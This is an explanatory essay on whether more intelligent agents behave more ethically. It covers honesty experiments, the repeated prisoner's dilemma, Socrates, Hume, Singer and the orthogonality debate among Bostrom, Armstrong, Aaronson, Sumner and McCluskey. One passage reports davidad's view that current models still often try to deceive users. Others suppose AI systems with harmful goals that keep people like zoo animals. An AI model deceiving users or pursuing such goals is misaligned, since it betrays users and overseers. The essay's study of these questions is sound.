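# Intelligence and ethical behaviour: do more capable agents act better, and is honesty a costly signal?

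## What the question asks and the ideas it needs

Moral philosophers, psychologists and economists study how intelligence relates to ethical behaviour, as do, more recently, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI). Intelligence here means skill at reasoning and problem solving. Psychologists measure it in people with tests such as the Raven test, in which the taker completes abstract visual patterns. AI developers measure it in their systems with benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems, though "capability" is the broader and more common word for AI. Ethical behaviour means actions such as telling the truth, keeping agreements and not harming others. Much of it is restraint, which means declining a gain that the agent could have had by breaking a rule or harming someone. Researchers want to know whether more capable agents behave more ethically, and what an observer may infer about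 an agent that does.

Suppose a grain trader known to be clever finds that a customer has paid the same invoice twice. The customer keeps poor books and would not have noticed, but the trader returns the second payment. An observer might credit the trader's values, since the money belonged to someone else. The observer might equally credit foresight, since even a careless customer may one day hire an accountant who finds the error, or wealth, since a rich trader would hardly miss the sum. These motives lead to different behaviour only when circumstances change. A trader moved by foresight would keep the money if the customer were retiring and the records had burnt. A trader who returned it only because they could afford to might keep it after a bad year.

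Researchers have staged small versions of this puzzle. Azar, Yosef and Bar-Eli (2013), in *Do customers return excessive change in a restaurant?*, studied cash-paying customers who received 10 or 40 shekels too much in change (about $3 or $12), and 128 of 192 kept it. Procházka, Fedoseeva and Houdek (2021), in *A field experiment on dishonesty*, repeated the experiment in two Czech restaurants, where 70% of 219 customers returned the money. When the excess was 20 crowns (under a euro), regulars and one-time customers returned it at similar rates (63% and 61%). When it was 100 crowns, every regular returned it, compared with 71% of one-time customers. This pattern fits foresight, because regulars risk losing their welcome, but it fits fondness for the staff equally well. The evidence for the pattern is also a little weak, because the extra effect of the larger sum on regulars fell just short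 of the usual threshold for statistical significance once the researchers controlled for the other variables they had recorded.

### Judgement, stated values and conduct

Intelligence might improve an agent's moral judgement, which is its ability to work out which act is right and why. It might also improve the agent's stated values, which are what it says it cares about, or its conduct, which is what it does when something is at stake. The trader could reason well about property, tell a survey that honesty matters most, and still keep the second payment.

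Measures of morality differ in how much they depend on intelligence. A typical test of moral judgement presents a dilemma and scores the maturity of the reasoning behind the answer. The evidence that intelligent people do better on such tests is mixed, even though one might expect them to do well almost regardless of how they live. *Intelligence and Moral Development* (2025) reviews several studies in which gifted adolescents reasoned at a higher level than their peers. It also covers a 2016 study by Beißert and Hasselhorn, in which 129 German children aged six to eight heard picture stories about wrongs such as stealing sweets or hiding someone's things. The children's intelligence scores correlated neither with the reasons they gave nor with the guilt they attributed. The review also makes the fair criticism that many of the older studies took a place in a gifted programme as proof of intelligence.

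Anyone can easily claim to hold good values, and a clever respondent can often see which answer the questioner would like. In *Clever Enough to Tell the Truth*, Ruffle and Tobol (2016) gave 156 Israeli civilians a task in which they could gain by lying, and also asked them how truthful they generally were. Their answers did not predict what they reported in the task, and 18% of respondents contradicted themselves when asked nearly the same question twice in different words.

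People with normal intelligence can still behave badly. *Intelligence and Moral Development* cites a 1999 study of patients whose prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, was damaged before they were 16 months old. They had normal language and intelligence, yet they shoplifted, behaved aggressively and did not respond to punishment. They had also failed to learn moral rules, so the study shows that moral judgement and conduct can both fail when intelligence is intact, but not that conduct can fail when judgement is sound.

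There is also a statistical reason why a link between one pair of traits need not carry over to another pair. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. Suppose intelligence correlates at 0.3 with good judgement, and good judgement at 0.3 with good conduct. Given those two figures alone, the correlation between intelligence and good conduct could be anywhere from −0.82 to 1. If intelligence affects conduct only through judgement, the expected correlation is the product, 0.09, which a study of a few hundred people would probably fail to detect.

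Different measures of conduct are not closely correlated either. In *Do cheaters in the lab also cheat in the field?*, Potters and Stoop (2016) gave participants a game in which they could cheat, then deliberately overpaid some of them by bank transfer and e-mailed them to say what they had earned and ask whether the money had arrived. This is very nearly the trader's situation. People with suspiciously high winnings in the game were less likely to mention the overpayment, but the correlation was only 0.31.

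### How intelligence and good conduct could come to be linked

If intelligence and ethical behaviour are correlated, it could be because intelligence changes what an agent wants. A person who understands more about other people's lives may come to care about them, and behave better for that reason.

Intelligence could also make an agent better at predicting consequences without changing what it wants. Wiggam, whose 1941 paper *Intelligence and Moral Development* examines, thought bright children behave well because they can see that doing so turns out best. An agent like this behaves well only when its circumstances make that the best way to get what it wants.

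Intelligence may instead have no effect on conduct, because something else causes both. Schooling may raise test scores and also teach rules. Wealth buys tuition and makes small thefts pointless. Self-control helps a person sit through a test and resist taking a wallet. Selection can also mislead. If the cleverest thieves escape arrest, a study of convicted thieves will make clever people look more honest than they are.

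Ruffle and Tobol's study of soldiers, which preceded their study of civilians, shows how hard it is to separate these routes. Soldiers with higher scores on the Israeli army's entrance assessment lied less in the experiment. But the assessment measures more than intelligence. For men, a third of the score comes from an interview in which the interviewer watches for signs of lying, and another 17% comes from educational record. Soldiers might also have been repaying the army for a good score, or protecting their chances of becoming officers. To test whether they were repaying the army, Ruffle and Tobol asked soldiers to state their own scores. Soldiers' true scores predicted their honesty, but the scores they believed they had did not. The civilians had left the army and took part in a shopping mall for cash, so they had no chance of becoming officers to protect, and those with higher scores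 were still more honest. Schooling is harder to rule out, because civilians who had finished high school also reported more honestly, though the difference was of borderline significance.

### The prisoner's dilemma, played once and played repeatedly

To judge whether calculation alone could produce good conduct, we need a model of when good conduct benefits the agent. The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), most accounts credit the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked on it at the Rand Corporation in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor invites to inform on each other. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and neither can hold the other to a promise. The payoffs below, in points, come from *Intelligence, Personality and Gains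 from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016), which used them with students at the University of Warwick.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | A gets 48, B gets 48 | A gets 12, B gets 50 |
| A defects | A gets 50, B gets 12 | A gets 25, B gets 25 |

In a single round, if B cooperates, A gets 50 by defecting and 48 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 25 by defecting and 12 by cooperating. A does better by defecting whatever B does, and B can reason the same way, so two self-interested players end with 25 each when they could have had 48 each by cooperating. The same dilemma arises with any payoffs that satisfy T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to defect alone, R the reward for joint cooperation, P the punishment for joint defection, and S the payoff for cooperating alone.

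Repeating the game changes this, because a player can respond to a defection in the next round. Suppose B cooperates until A defects, then defects forever. Game theorists call this strategy "grim". If A defects, A gains 2 points now but loses 23 in every later round. Cooperating is then better for A if further rounds are likely enough and A cares enough about them.

If the players know which round is last, a calculating player defects in it, because nobody can punish him afterwards. Since that defection will happen regardless, the threat of it can't deter defection in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. John Nash, in comments on Flood and Dresher's draft, distinguished this case from a game of indefinite length. He pointed out that a fixed chance of the game ending after each round has the same effect as discounting later payoffs at a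 fixed rate. Economists use the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, for the weight a player gives to the next round relative to the present one.

Proto and colleagues sorted students into separate sessions by Raven score, without telling them how they had been sorted, and had them play a repeated game with a 75% chance of another round each time. Both groups began with similar rates of cooperation. With experience, the high scorers' rate rose to between 80% and 90%, while the low scorers' stayed at about 40%. The low scorers were more prone to defect immediately after a round in which both players had cooperated, gaining 2 points but ending the cooperation. When asked afterwards whether they had cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice, the two groups gave similar answers.

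When the researchers cut the chance of another round to 50%, cooperation was low in both groups in all but one session. So the high scorers had no general inclination to be nice, which suggests they had cooperated out of calculation rather than because intelligence gave them better goals. But calculation doesn't explain everything. Even at 50%, players can expect one more round on average, so defecting against a grim partner gains 2 points and loses an expected 23. Cooperation could have earned them more points there too, if they had trusted each other to keep it up. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* that this kind of trust is fragile. Cooperation fell when players learned each other's intelligence, because the cleverer ones trusted less able partners less.

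### The die-roll task

In the repeated game, a partner sees every defection. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008), in *Lies in Disguise*, devised a task to study honesty without a witness. People roll a die in private, report the number, and are paid according to what they report. In the simplest version, each point on the die pays the same amount. A fair die averages (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6)/6 = 3.5, so the reports of a large honest group will average close to 3.5.

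One person's report of a six doesn't prove a lie, since one in six honest rolls is a six. An average of 4 from ten people is only weak evidence of lying, because the average of ten fair rolls typically differs from 3.5 by about half a point. For 427 people, the typical difference is only 0.08. The 427 soldiers in Ruffle and Tobol's experiment, who earned half an hour's early leave for each point they reported, averaged 3.87, which is more than four times that distance above 3.5. Some of them lied, and although nobody can tell which ones, a researcher can still test whether lying is related to intelligence by comparing the average reports of people with high and low intelligence test scores.

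In the original version, a roll of one to five paid that number of Swiss francs and a six paid nothing, so honest reports would have earned 2.5 francs on average. The 389 students who took part for the first time in the basic version claimed about 3.5. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi use the zero payoff to estimate how many people were honest. Only 6.4% reported a six. Hardly anyone would lie to earn nothing, so these were presumably honest people who had rolled one. Honest people roll a six one time in six, so the share of honest people was about 6 × 6.4%, or 39%. By similar reasoning, at most 22% were people who would claim the full five francs whatever they rolled. Others seem to have lied but claimed less than the maximum. Four francs was claimed by 27%, when chance would have given 17%, perhaps because a four looks less like a lie.

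Nobody can prove that a participant in this task lied, but others may still suspect it. Ruffle and Tobol's soldiers reported fewer sixes than fives, possibly because their comrades would have seen anyone who left three hours early, the reward for a six. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi ran a more anonymous version in which students took their coins from an envelope, sealed the remainder inside and dropped it into a box at the door. The claims hardly changed, even though the experimenters could not tell who had claimed what.

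### Five views of the trader

People who have thought about cases like the trader's disagree about what lies behind the returned payment.

- Some hold that intelligence improves values, so that a cleverer trader tends to be a better one.
- Defenders of the orthogonality thesis hold that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, which leaves the trader's aims open however clever the trader is.
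- On a third view the trader is protecting a reputation, meaning what others believe from past dealings and the business those beliefs bring.
- Signalling theorists treat the returned money as a costly signal, an act that reveals ability or wealth because those who lack it could not afford to imitate it.
- Others hold that only a settled conscience, which does not consult the odds of discovery, would return the money in secret.

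## The view that greater intelligence makes agents more ethical

### Wrongdoing as ignorance

The oldest version of this view is that people do wrong because they misunderstand something. In Plato's *Protagoras*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC, Socrates thinks it is absurd to say that people do things they know are bad because pleasure overcomes them. He attributes this explanation to most people, who he says think of knowledge as a slave that any passion can drag about.

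Plato's Socrates starts from an assumption he thinks most people share, that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and pain the only thing bad in itself. Overeating is then bad only because it leads later to illness or poverty, which are painful. Someone "overcome by pleasure" has therefore accepted a larger amount of bad in exchange for a smaller amount of good. Nobody who saw both amounts clearly would do that, so the person must have misjudged them. Socrates suggests this happens because near pleasures look bigger than distant ones, just as near objects do. People therefore need an art of measurement that corrects for distance. He concludes that giving in to pleasure is ignorance, and that nobody willingly goes after what he thinks is evil.

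An economist would treat such a choice as a preference, reflecting a low discount factor, whereas Socrates treats it as a mistake that a better reasoner would not make. The low-scoring students who broke off cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma fit his description fairly well.

But Socrates asks people to measure only their own pains. A trader who keeps a second payment that nobody will ever trace has measured correctly and gained by it. To argue against keeping the money, Socrates needs another of his beliefs, that injustice damages the soul of the person who commits it. This belief appears especially in the *Crito*, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Shorter Ethical Works*. Anyone who doubts it can accept the whole argument about measurement and still keep the money.

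The encyclopedia also notes that Socrates must mean a demanding kind of knowledge, at least as strict as the expertise of a navigator or a doctor. Clever people who cheat are then not counterexamples, because they lack this knowledge. This answers the objection but makes the doctrine very hard to test, because any wrong act counts as proof that the person lacked the knowledge. Scholars also dispute whether Socrates believed the conclusion or was only showing Protagoras, who claimed that virtue could be taught, what that claim committed him to.

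### Reasoning and the expanding circle

In *The Expanding Circle*, the philosopher Peter Singer (1981) gives a reason why intelligence might lead people to care about others, and not only about their own later pains. He compares reasoning to an escalator that goes up out of sight. The people who first cut notches in sticks to keep count didn't know this would lead to square roots and irrational numbers, but each step followed from the one before. He thinks ethics developed in a similar way, though he admits that he lacks hard evidence about the early stages.

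Our ancestors, like other social animals, already helped their relatives and those who returned favours. Once they could talk, they could ask each other for reasons. Suppose a member of the tribe says that she may take other people's nuts but nobody may take hers. The others will want to know why the cases differ, and "it benefits me" will not persuade them. Saying that good warriors deserve more might, but it commits her to giving the same share to anyone who fights as well, and to losing her own share when her strength fails.

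For a long time, people justified their conduct only by custom. That changed when they met foreigners with different customs. Singer retells a story from Herodotus in which the Persian king Darius asked some Greeks what he would have to pay them to eat their dead fathers, and asked some Indians, who did eat theirs, what he would have to pay them to burn them. Both groups were appalled. Once people see that customs differ, they can ask what justifies their own, and an appeal to custom is no longer enough. Singer argues that the rational answer is to give equal weight to the interests of everyone an act affects. This principle isn't limited to a tribe, nation or species, so it covers most animals as well. An agent's moral circle is the set of beings whose interests it counts, and on this account reasoning tends to widen it.

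Singer's account explains well why moral argument moves in the direction it does. The step from offering impartial reasons to giving everyone's interests equal weight seems less secure. "Warriors deserve more" is impartial in form, and Singer says that customs can oppress women or the poor even when the victims accept them as proper. He considers at length one rival principle, that everyone should pursue their own interests whatever the result, and objects that no group of rational beings would have reason to adopt a principle that could be so disastrous for its members. That objection seems right, but it doesn't rule out other rival principles.

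Singer says explicitly that he is asking what morality a group could reasonably choose, not what it is rational for any one person to do. An intelligent person might understand that the group requires impartial reasons and become good at inventing them. Singer responds to this sort of cynicism by arguing that even a pretence of impartiality gives moral argument a foothold, because other people can hold the speaker to what she said.

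In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Steven Pinker applies the idea of an "escalator of reason" to recent history. He starts from the Flynn effect, the steady rise in intelligence test scores over the twentieth century. By his figures, an average teenager today would have scored 130 in 1910, better than 98% of people at the time. The gains were largest on tests of abstract reasoning, such as the Raven test. Pinker proposes that people who are used to reasoning about hypothetical cases find it easier to step outside their own point of view, and that this helped reduce violence and spread civil rights after the Second World War.

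Schooling, wealth and contact between groups all grew over the same decades, so the timing alone does not show that abstract reasoning was the cause. Scores were also rising during the first half of the century, which included both world wars. Pinker limits his argument to reasoners who care about their own well-being and live among others who can affect it and argue back, so it would not cover a reasoner that nobody else could hurt or help.

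In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson applies a similar reading of history to AI. He writes that education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them, and credits it with the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women. He argues that if this is true, intelligence and goals can't be unrelated in practice. He grants that a brilliant mind devoted to making paperclips is possible, but thinks someone would have to work to keep its goals and its understanding so far apart.

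His main example is the Second World War, which he calls a civilisation-scale test. He argues that the more moral side won partly because being more moral attracted the cleverer people, while the academics who became Nazis were mostly second-rate. This is weak evidence that intelligence leads people to choose the better side. Germany dismissed its Jewish scientists in 1933, so many of the physicists who later worked for the Allies had been driven out. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, two of Hitler's most committed supporters in German physics, had both won the Nobel Prize.

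### The argument from moral realism

Moral realists hold that some acts are right or wrong as a matter of fact, whatever anyone thinks about them. If they are correct, there is a shorter route from intelligence to good conduct. *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* sets it out in steps, which come to this:

1. There are true facts about morality.
2. Intelligence tends to give agents true beliefs.
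3. Moral facts are part of reality, so intelligence tends to give agents true moral beliefs.
4. Believing that an act is wrong is a strong reason and motive not to do it, so moral beliefs constrain an agent's final goals.
5. A superintelligent agent, one that far exceeds people in reasoning, will therefore probably have goals that fit true moral beliefs, and will behave morally.

Many philosophers reject the first premise, but the argument is only about what follows if it is true. The third premise is less certain than it seems. Intelligence may well help with both physical and moral questions, but experience reliably corrects only mistakes about the physical ones. An engineer with a false belief about steel finds out when the bridge falls down, whereas a slave owner with a false belief about the morality of slavery could prosper all his life.

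The fourth premise is the weakest. Moral externalists deny it, holding that a person can sincerely judge an act to be wrong and have no motivation to avoid it. One reader of the argument distinguishes three things that the premise treats as one: believing that there is an objectively privileged moral system in which an act is wrong, believing that the act is wrong, and deciding not to do it. An AI could know the moral facts as an atheist historian knows what canon law forbids, without being motivated to follow them.

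The essay offers two defences of the premise in a footnote. The stronger is that for an ideally rational agent, judging an act wrong is a decisive reason against making it a goal. This nearly makes good conduct part of the definition of rationality, and an AI could be extremely good at science and planning without being rational in this sense. The weaker defence is that moral beliefs give a sufficiently rational agent some motivation, which other motives may outweigh. This is much easier to believe, but "probably" in the conclusion then depends on how strong the other motives are, which the argument doesn't address.

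Even a sound version of this view would be less reassuring than it seems. If people are badly wrong about morality, an agent with true moral beliefs might do things that most of them would find monstrous.

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues for a similar conclusion from how an AI would acquire its goals. Nobody can write out a complicated goal in full. For example, an AI told to maximise paperclips would have to work out whether staples count, or clips too small to hold paper. So it must learn what its goal is, and Petersen argues that learning a final goal means reasoning about it until the agent's aims and beliefs fit together.

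An agent with coherent aims has to cooperate with its own future selves. Petersen illustrates this with the borrowed case of Hortense, who doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday. She books surgery without anaesthetic for a Tuesday to save money, but she knows she will be horrified when the day comes, so she has to hire thugs to drag her there. A coherent agent doesn't work against itself in this way. But software that can copy and alter itself has no sharp boundary between its future selves and other agents. The continuity of purpose that links it to its successors also links it to the people who made it, and through them to everyone whose aims shaped theirs. Petersen thinks an agent that tries to reconcile all those aims in order to settle its own is doing something very like ethics.

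Petersen puts the chance that superintelligence would automatically be ethical at about 30%, and accepts that his argument would not apply to an AI with a simple, fully specified goal. He concedes that coherence alone may not be enough to make an agent ethical, citing the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly consistent Caligula who aims to maximise suffering. The backward step also seems doubtful, because a daughter can work out exactly why her parents wanted her to be a doctor and still not want to be one.

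David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known as davidad, thinks that recent AI systems already support a milder claim. In *Dialogue*, an exchange from 2026, he accepts that an agent could in principle be good at strategy without being moral. In practice, he argues, the most efficient way to build a capable system is to have it learn nearly all human concepts, including goodness, and make them more coherent. He believes that leading models reached this point somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. He also agrees that they still often try to deceive their users, so by his own account, learning the concept of goodness does not reliably make them act well. Much of his confidence comes from long conversations with the models. His opponent replies that models give contradictory moral answers depending on the prompt, and that their answers tend to reflect the psychology of the person talking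 to them.

### Sumner's version and McCluskey's reply

According to Peter McCluskey, an investor who writes about AI, the macroeconomist Scott Sumner sees a pattern in which more intelligent agents become more ethical, and is cautiously optimistic that AI will continue it. Sumner's view does not rely on moral facts. He presented it in 2025 at LessOnline, a gathering of bloggers and their readers, first in a conversation with the AI researcher Nate Soares and then in a debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, published as *Will AI Have a Moral Compass?* (2025). McCluskey summarised and answered both.

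McCluskey reads Sumner as following the American philosopher Richard Rorty, who denied that moral beliefs are made true by facts independent of human practice. Rorty thought a moral belief could be true only in a weaker sense that depends on a society and its history, and that moral progress consists mainly of feeling sympathy for more kinds of people. On this view, Sumner does not need the first premise of the realist argument, but he does need some other reason to expect intelligence to increase sympathy. Rorty himself thought novels and journalism did more than reasoning to increase it.

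Sumner claims that an unaligned AI, one whose goals do not match those of its makers, may well have better ethics than an aligned one. If Nazis had built an AI that shared their values, it would have despised Jews, whereas an unaligned one might have come to sympathise with Jews. Our own culture is probably making moral mistakes too, and a wiser AI could correct them if it had not been made to share them.

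McCluskey thinks this is partly right but probably depends on the Nazis' moral system containing contradictions. Reasoning can change a belief by showing that it conflicts with something else the reasoner accepts. An AI that started from Nazi values and also cared about factual accuracy might notice that the racial theories were false. One with a consistent hatred would have no contradiction to find, much like Gibbard's Caligula. And an AI that had failed to absorb its makers' values could have almost any others, including some with no place for Jews or Nazis.

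His main reply, in *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* (2025), is that Sumner's optimism combines two predictions. The first is that the agents who dominate the world will cooperate with each other, partly because their ethics are at least as advanced as ours. The second is that they will also cooperate with humans.

McCluskey puts the chance that dominant agents will cooperate at more than 90%. Cooperation benefits those who take part, and its growth shows up in fairly objective measures such as economic output and life expectancy. He suggests that the trend extends to biology, where single cells joined to form animals and plants. That example also shows how limited such cooperation can be, since the cells of a predator cooperate with one another to digest other animals.

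He is much less sure that people will be included. The usual evidence is that the moral circle has grown, but people judge that growth by today's standards, so it would look like progress even if it were a passing fashion. McCluskey points to an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who argues that the circle has also shrunk, since gods, ancestors and the dead have lost most of the strong claims they once had on the living. Nobody thinks the circle should include pet rocks, so a bigger circle is not always better.

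*Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* proposes looking at how people treat animals, because the gap in ability between them is large. Most people seem to know of moral objections to factory-farmed chicken, but McCluskey's impression is that their response depends mostly on cost. Greater wealth makes the treatment of animals slightly better, and greater intelligence does not. Cats generally do far better than chickens. The same person often feeds a cat and eats chicken on the same evening, so that person's intelligence can't explain the difference. It has more to do with what each animal costs and offers, and perhaps with what neighbours infer from kindness to it.

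McCluskey uses children to illustrate a different risk. Parents love their children and are far more capable than them, yet over his lifetime parents have increasingly stopped letting their children wander. He compares such children to zoo animals, whose keepers protect them at the expense of their happiness. An AI might treat people the same way, so a place in the moral circle would not guarantee a life that people would choose.

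McCluskey's examples are impressions, and he offers no data for the claim about intelligence and animals. But they are enough to show that Sumner's trend is uncertain where it matters most, which is all he needs to show. They also fit Pinker's condition that the reasoners live among others who can affect them. Chickens can't bargain, and if AI systems come to need nothing from people, the pressures that widened the circle of moral concern among humans may not apply to those systems.

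### Psychopathy as a test

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose signs include shallow emotion, manipulation and lack of remorse. Psychopaths can have normal or high intelligence, which is a problem for the view that intelligence brings concern for others. According to McCluskey, Sumner's position implies that psychopaths cannot empathise because something is missing from their cognition. McCluskey disagreed, relying on an AI search engine's summary of expert opinion. According to that summary, psychopaths can empathise but usually don't unless it serves their goals or someone prompts them.

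The research partly supports that summary. Meffert, Gazzola and colleagues (2013) scanned the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other people while they watched films of one hand touching another affectionately, hurting it or pushing it away. The brain regions that respond when people have these experiences themselves were less active in the psychopathic offenders. The difference became much smaller when the researchers told everyone to try to feel what the people in the films were feeling.

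Decety and colleagues (2013) found a deficit that persisted even when people were asked to imagine another person's pain. They showed 121 prisoners pictures of painful injuries and asked them to imagine the injury happening to themselves or to someone else. Those high in psychopathy had a typical brain response when they imagined their own pain but an abnormal one when they imagined someone else's. So it is too simple to say that psychopaths have full empathy and choose not to use it. Brain activity is also an indirect measure of empathy, and a person can register another's pain without minding it.

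Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) gave psychopathic offenders moral dilemmas and found that they judged the dilemmas much as other people did. The offenders may only have known which answers people expect. Even so, the result is what one would predict if the fourth premise of the realist argument were false and a person could know which acts are wrong without being moved by that knowledge.

Sumner could fairly reply that a mind with a weak spontaneous response to other people's pain is missing something. But intelligence tests don't measure that response, and people can reason very well without it. Psychopaths are a small minority, so intelligent people might still behave better on average. An AI, however, has no inherited tendency to flinch when somebody else is hurt, so its training would need to provide a substitute.

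## The view that intelligence leaves an agent's goals open

### Hume on reason and desire

Socrates rejected the popular idea that knowledge is a slave which any passion can drag about. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), the Scottish philosopher David Hume defended a similar idea, writing that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

Hume thought reason could work out how ideas are related, as in arithmetic, and discover what causes what, but neither ability gives anyone an aim. A merchant adds up an account because he wants to know what he owes, and if he wanted nothing, the total would not move him to act. By "passions" Hume meant desires and emotions of every kind, including gentle ones such as benevolence and kindness to children. He thought people mistake the gentle ones for reason because they cause so little disturbance, so someone who calmly does the decent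 thing may seem to be following reason alone.

On this view, reason still has a good deal of influence. A person who longs for a fruit stops wanting it on learning that it tastes foul. But a desire that involves no mistake is not contrary to reason. In Hume's most extreme example, it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. The grain trader can learn by reasoning that keeping the second payment will hurt the customer. If the trader does not care about that, then on Hume's view the trader has made no error that further reasoning could correct.

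### Bostrom's and Armstrong's arguments

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) named the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis holds that an agent could have almost any combination of intelligence and final goals. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, whereas an instrumental goal is a step towards something else. By intelligence, Bostrom means roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning".

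His main argument is that a search for good plans can serve any goal. A route-finding program works equally well for an ambulance driver and a bank robber. An AI could likewise devote enormous intelligence to making paperclips or to counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

Hume's theory would support the thesis, because it implies that no belief can motivate an agent without some desire. But Bostrom does not rely on Hume. Even if some moral beliefs motivate people by themselves, an agent might have a desire strong enough to outweigh them, as people with severe addictions sometimes do. It might also be highly intelligent and never acquire those beliefs, or its design might be so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire.

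Bostrom also separates intelligence from rationality in the fuller sense that some philosophers use. Petersen's Hortense comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a hedonist with the same indifference to future Tuesdays and thought this indifference irrational. Bostrom is willing to grant that, because the hedonist could still be excellent at planning, and an agent's power comes from its skill at planning.

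In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong (2013) defends a narrower version of the thesis because he thinks the original is false if taken literally. An agent that wanted to be much less intelligent would not stay intelligent for long, and an agent whose goal took five planets' worth of material to write down could not function. He argues that, apart from such cases, highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any final goal.

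He starts with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that maximises whatever reward it receives. No computer could run AIXI, so he turns to practical agents. He argues that anyone who denies that such an agent could pursue some goal G would have to believe that a whole society, highly motivated and with a million years to work on it, could not design an efficient system that pursued G.

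His argument about oracles is more persuasive. An oracle is a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. Suppose an engineer connects one to an AI of ordinary human ability that has goal G. The second AI queries the oracle about each of its options and picks the one that best achieves G. Together they make up a superintelligent agent with goal G. The argument seems to hold even if nobody ever builds an oracle, or if any oracle would refuse to help an agent with bad goals. Every superintelligent planner needs the ability to predict consequences, and it is hard to see why that ability should fail whenever it serves the wrong goal.

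### Three claims under one name

People who argue about the orthogonality thesis often have different claims in mind:

- **Possibility:** a highly intelligent agent could have almost any final goal.
- **Likelihood:** there is a substantial chance that the capable AI systems people build will have harmful goals.
- **Independence:** intelligence and goals are uncorrelated among the agents people will actually build, so knowing how intelligent one is tells an observer nothing about what it wants.

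The name encourages confusion between possibility and independence, because "orthogonal" means at right angles but statisticians also use it to mean uncorrelated. Height and weight can be plotted on axes at right angles, and a very tall person can be very light, yet taller people still tend to be heavier. Bostrom and Armstrong argue mainly for possibility, but Armstrong also writes that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's goals, which a reader could easily take as a claim of independence. He accepts that his arguments don't prove the thesis for agents that people could build, though he thinks they make it more likely.

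Different evidence bears on each claim.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | One clear example, or a design that works with any goal | A proof that some ordinary goal cannot go with high intelligence |
| Likelihood | Training methods that often produce harmful goals | Training methods that reliably produce good ones |
| Independence | No pattern in the goals of a large, representative set of agents | A reliable pattern, whether good or bad |

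Armstrong begins with a list of scientists that includes the humanitarian Darwin, the vindictive Newton and Shirō Ishii, who directed Japan's biological warfare experiments on prisoners. The list is good evidence that capable scientists can be cruel, but very weak evidence about how often they are, because he picked the names to show variety.

Developers choose what to train an AI on and what behaviour to reward. They may still fail to give it the goals they intended, but how often they fail depends on their methods. Some people argue that a superintelligent AI would almost certainly have a disastrous goal because most possible goals would be disastrous for humanity, but this treats AI development as a random draw from all possible goals. Bostrom himself did not expect intelligence and goals to be independent in practice. In 2012 he thought that a simple goal, such as calculating the digits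 of pi, would probably be easier to build into an AI than human-like values. That guess looks doubtful for later systems, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing.

In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) distinguish a strong and a weak form of the possibility claim. The strong form holds that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence in every environment, while the weak form holds that each such combination is possible in at least one environment.

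An example from Bostrom suggests why the difference matters. Suppose agents can inspect one another's goals and will only make deals with agents that value keeping their word. An intelligent agent that wanted only paperclips might then make keeping its word a final goal, because the deals would bring it more paperclips. This is a problem for the strong form but not the weak form, since the same agent would have no such reason if it lived alone.

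### Aaronson's complaint about education

Aaronson grants the possibility claim but rejects what he calls the practical version of the thesis. He argues that anyone who accepts the practical version cannot regard education as a means of moral improvement, and would have to favour knowledge for people who share their values and ignorance for everyone else. He proposes instead a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", on which intelligence and goals are only partly independent.

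This counts somewhat against the independence claim, but only if that claim covers humans. One commenter on Aaronson's post replied that learning may usually make people better because of how human brains work, which would be little evidence about minds in general. Hume could agree, since a student who already cares about suffering may act differently after learning who suffers. Another commenter accepted part of the unwelcome conclusion, saying the world would be better if North Korea did not know how to make nuclear weapons. Aaronson had said much the same about A. Q. Khan, who helped Pakistan build its bomb.

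Education and intelligence are also less alike than the complaint implies. Schools teach rules, punish cheating and make children live with other people's demands, so they could improve pupils' conduct even if intelligence and goals were uncorrelated.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, made a different reply in the comments. He objected that all of Aaronson's evidence came from humans, who share most of their emotions and desires and, in recent times, much of their culture. He thought a paperclip maximiser might examine its goals and keep them, because reflection can lead to different final goals depending on where an agent starts.

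Aaronson answered that his claim was only about the minds people were likely to design. He expected these to resemble GPT, the model behind ChatGPT, in learning about the world and about what they ought to do "as part of the same package". Language models learn both from the same text, which makes a correlation more plausible but doesn't guarantee one. In a later post, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, about a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, he wrote that they had seen further than he had, but he was still about to debate Soares on orthogonality.

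### Can a general reasoner leave its goals alone?

In *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2023) gives the thesis roughly even odds of being true. Much of the case is a version of the moral realist argument, but one objection doesn't depend on moral realism. It is that imagining a brilliant paperclip maximiser, as people often do to defend the thesis, doesn't show that a superintelligent AI could be like that. People can also imagine a mind that is brilliant about everything except evolution, which it rejects, yet nobody expects a superintelligent AI to reject evolution.

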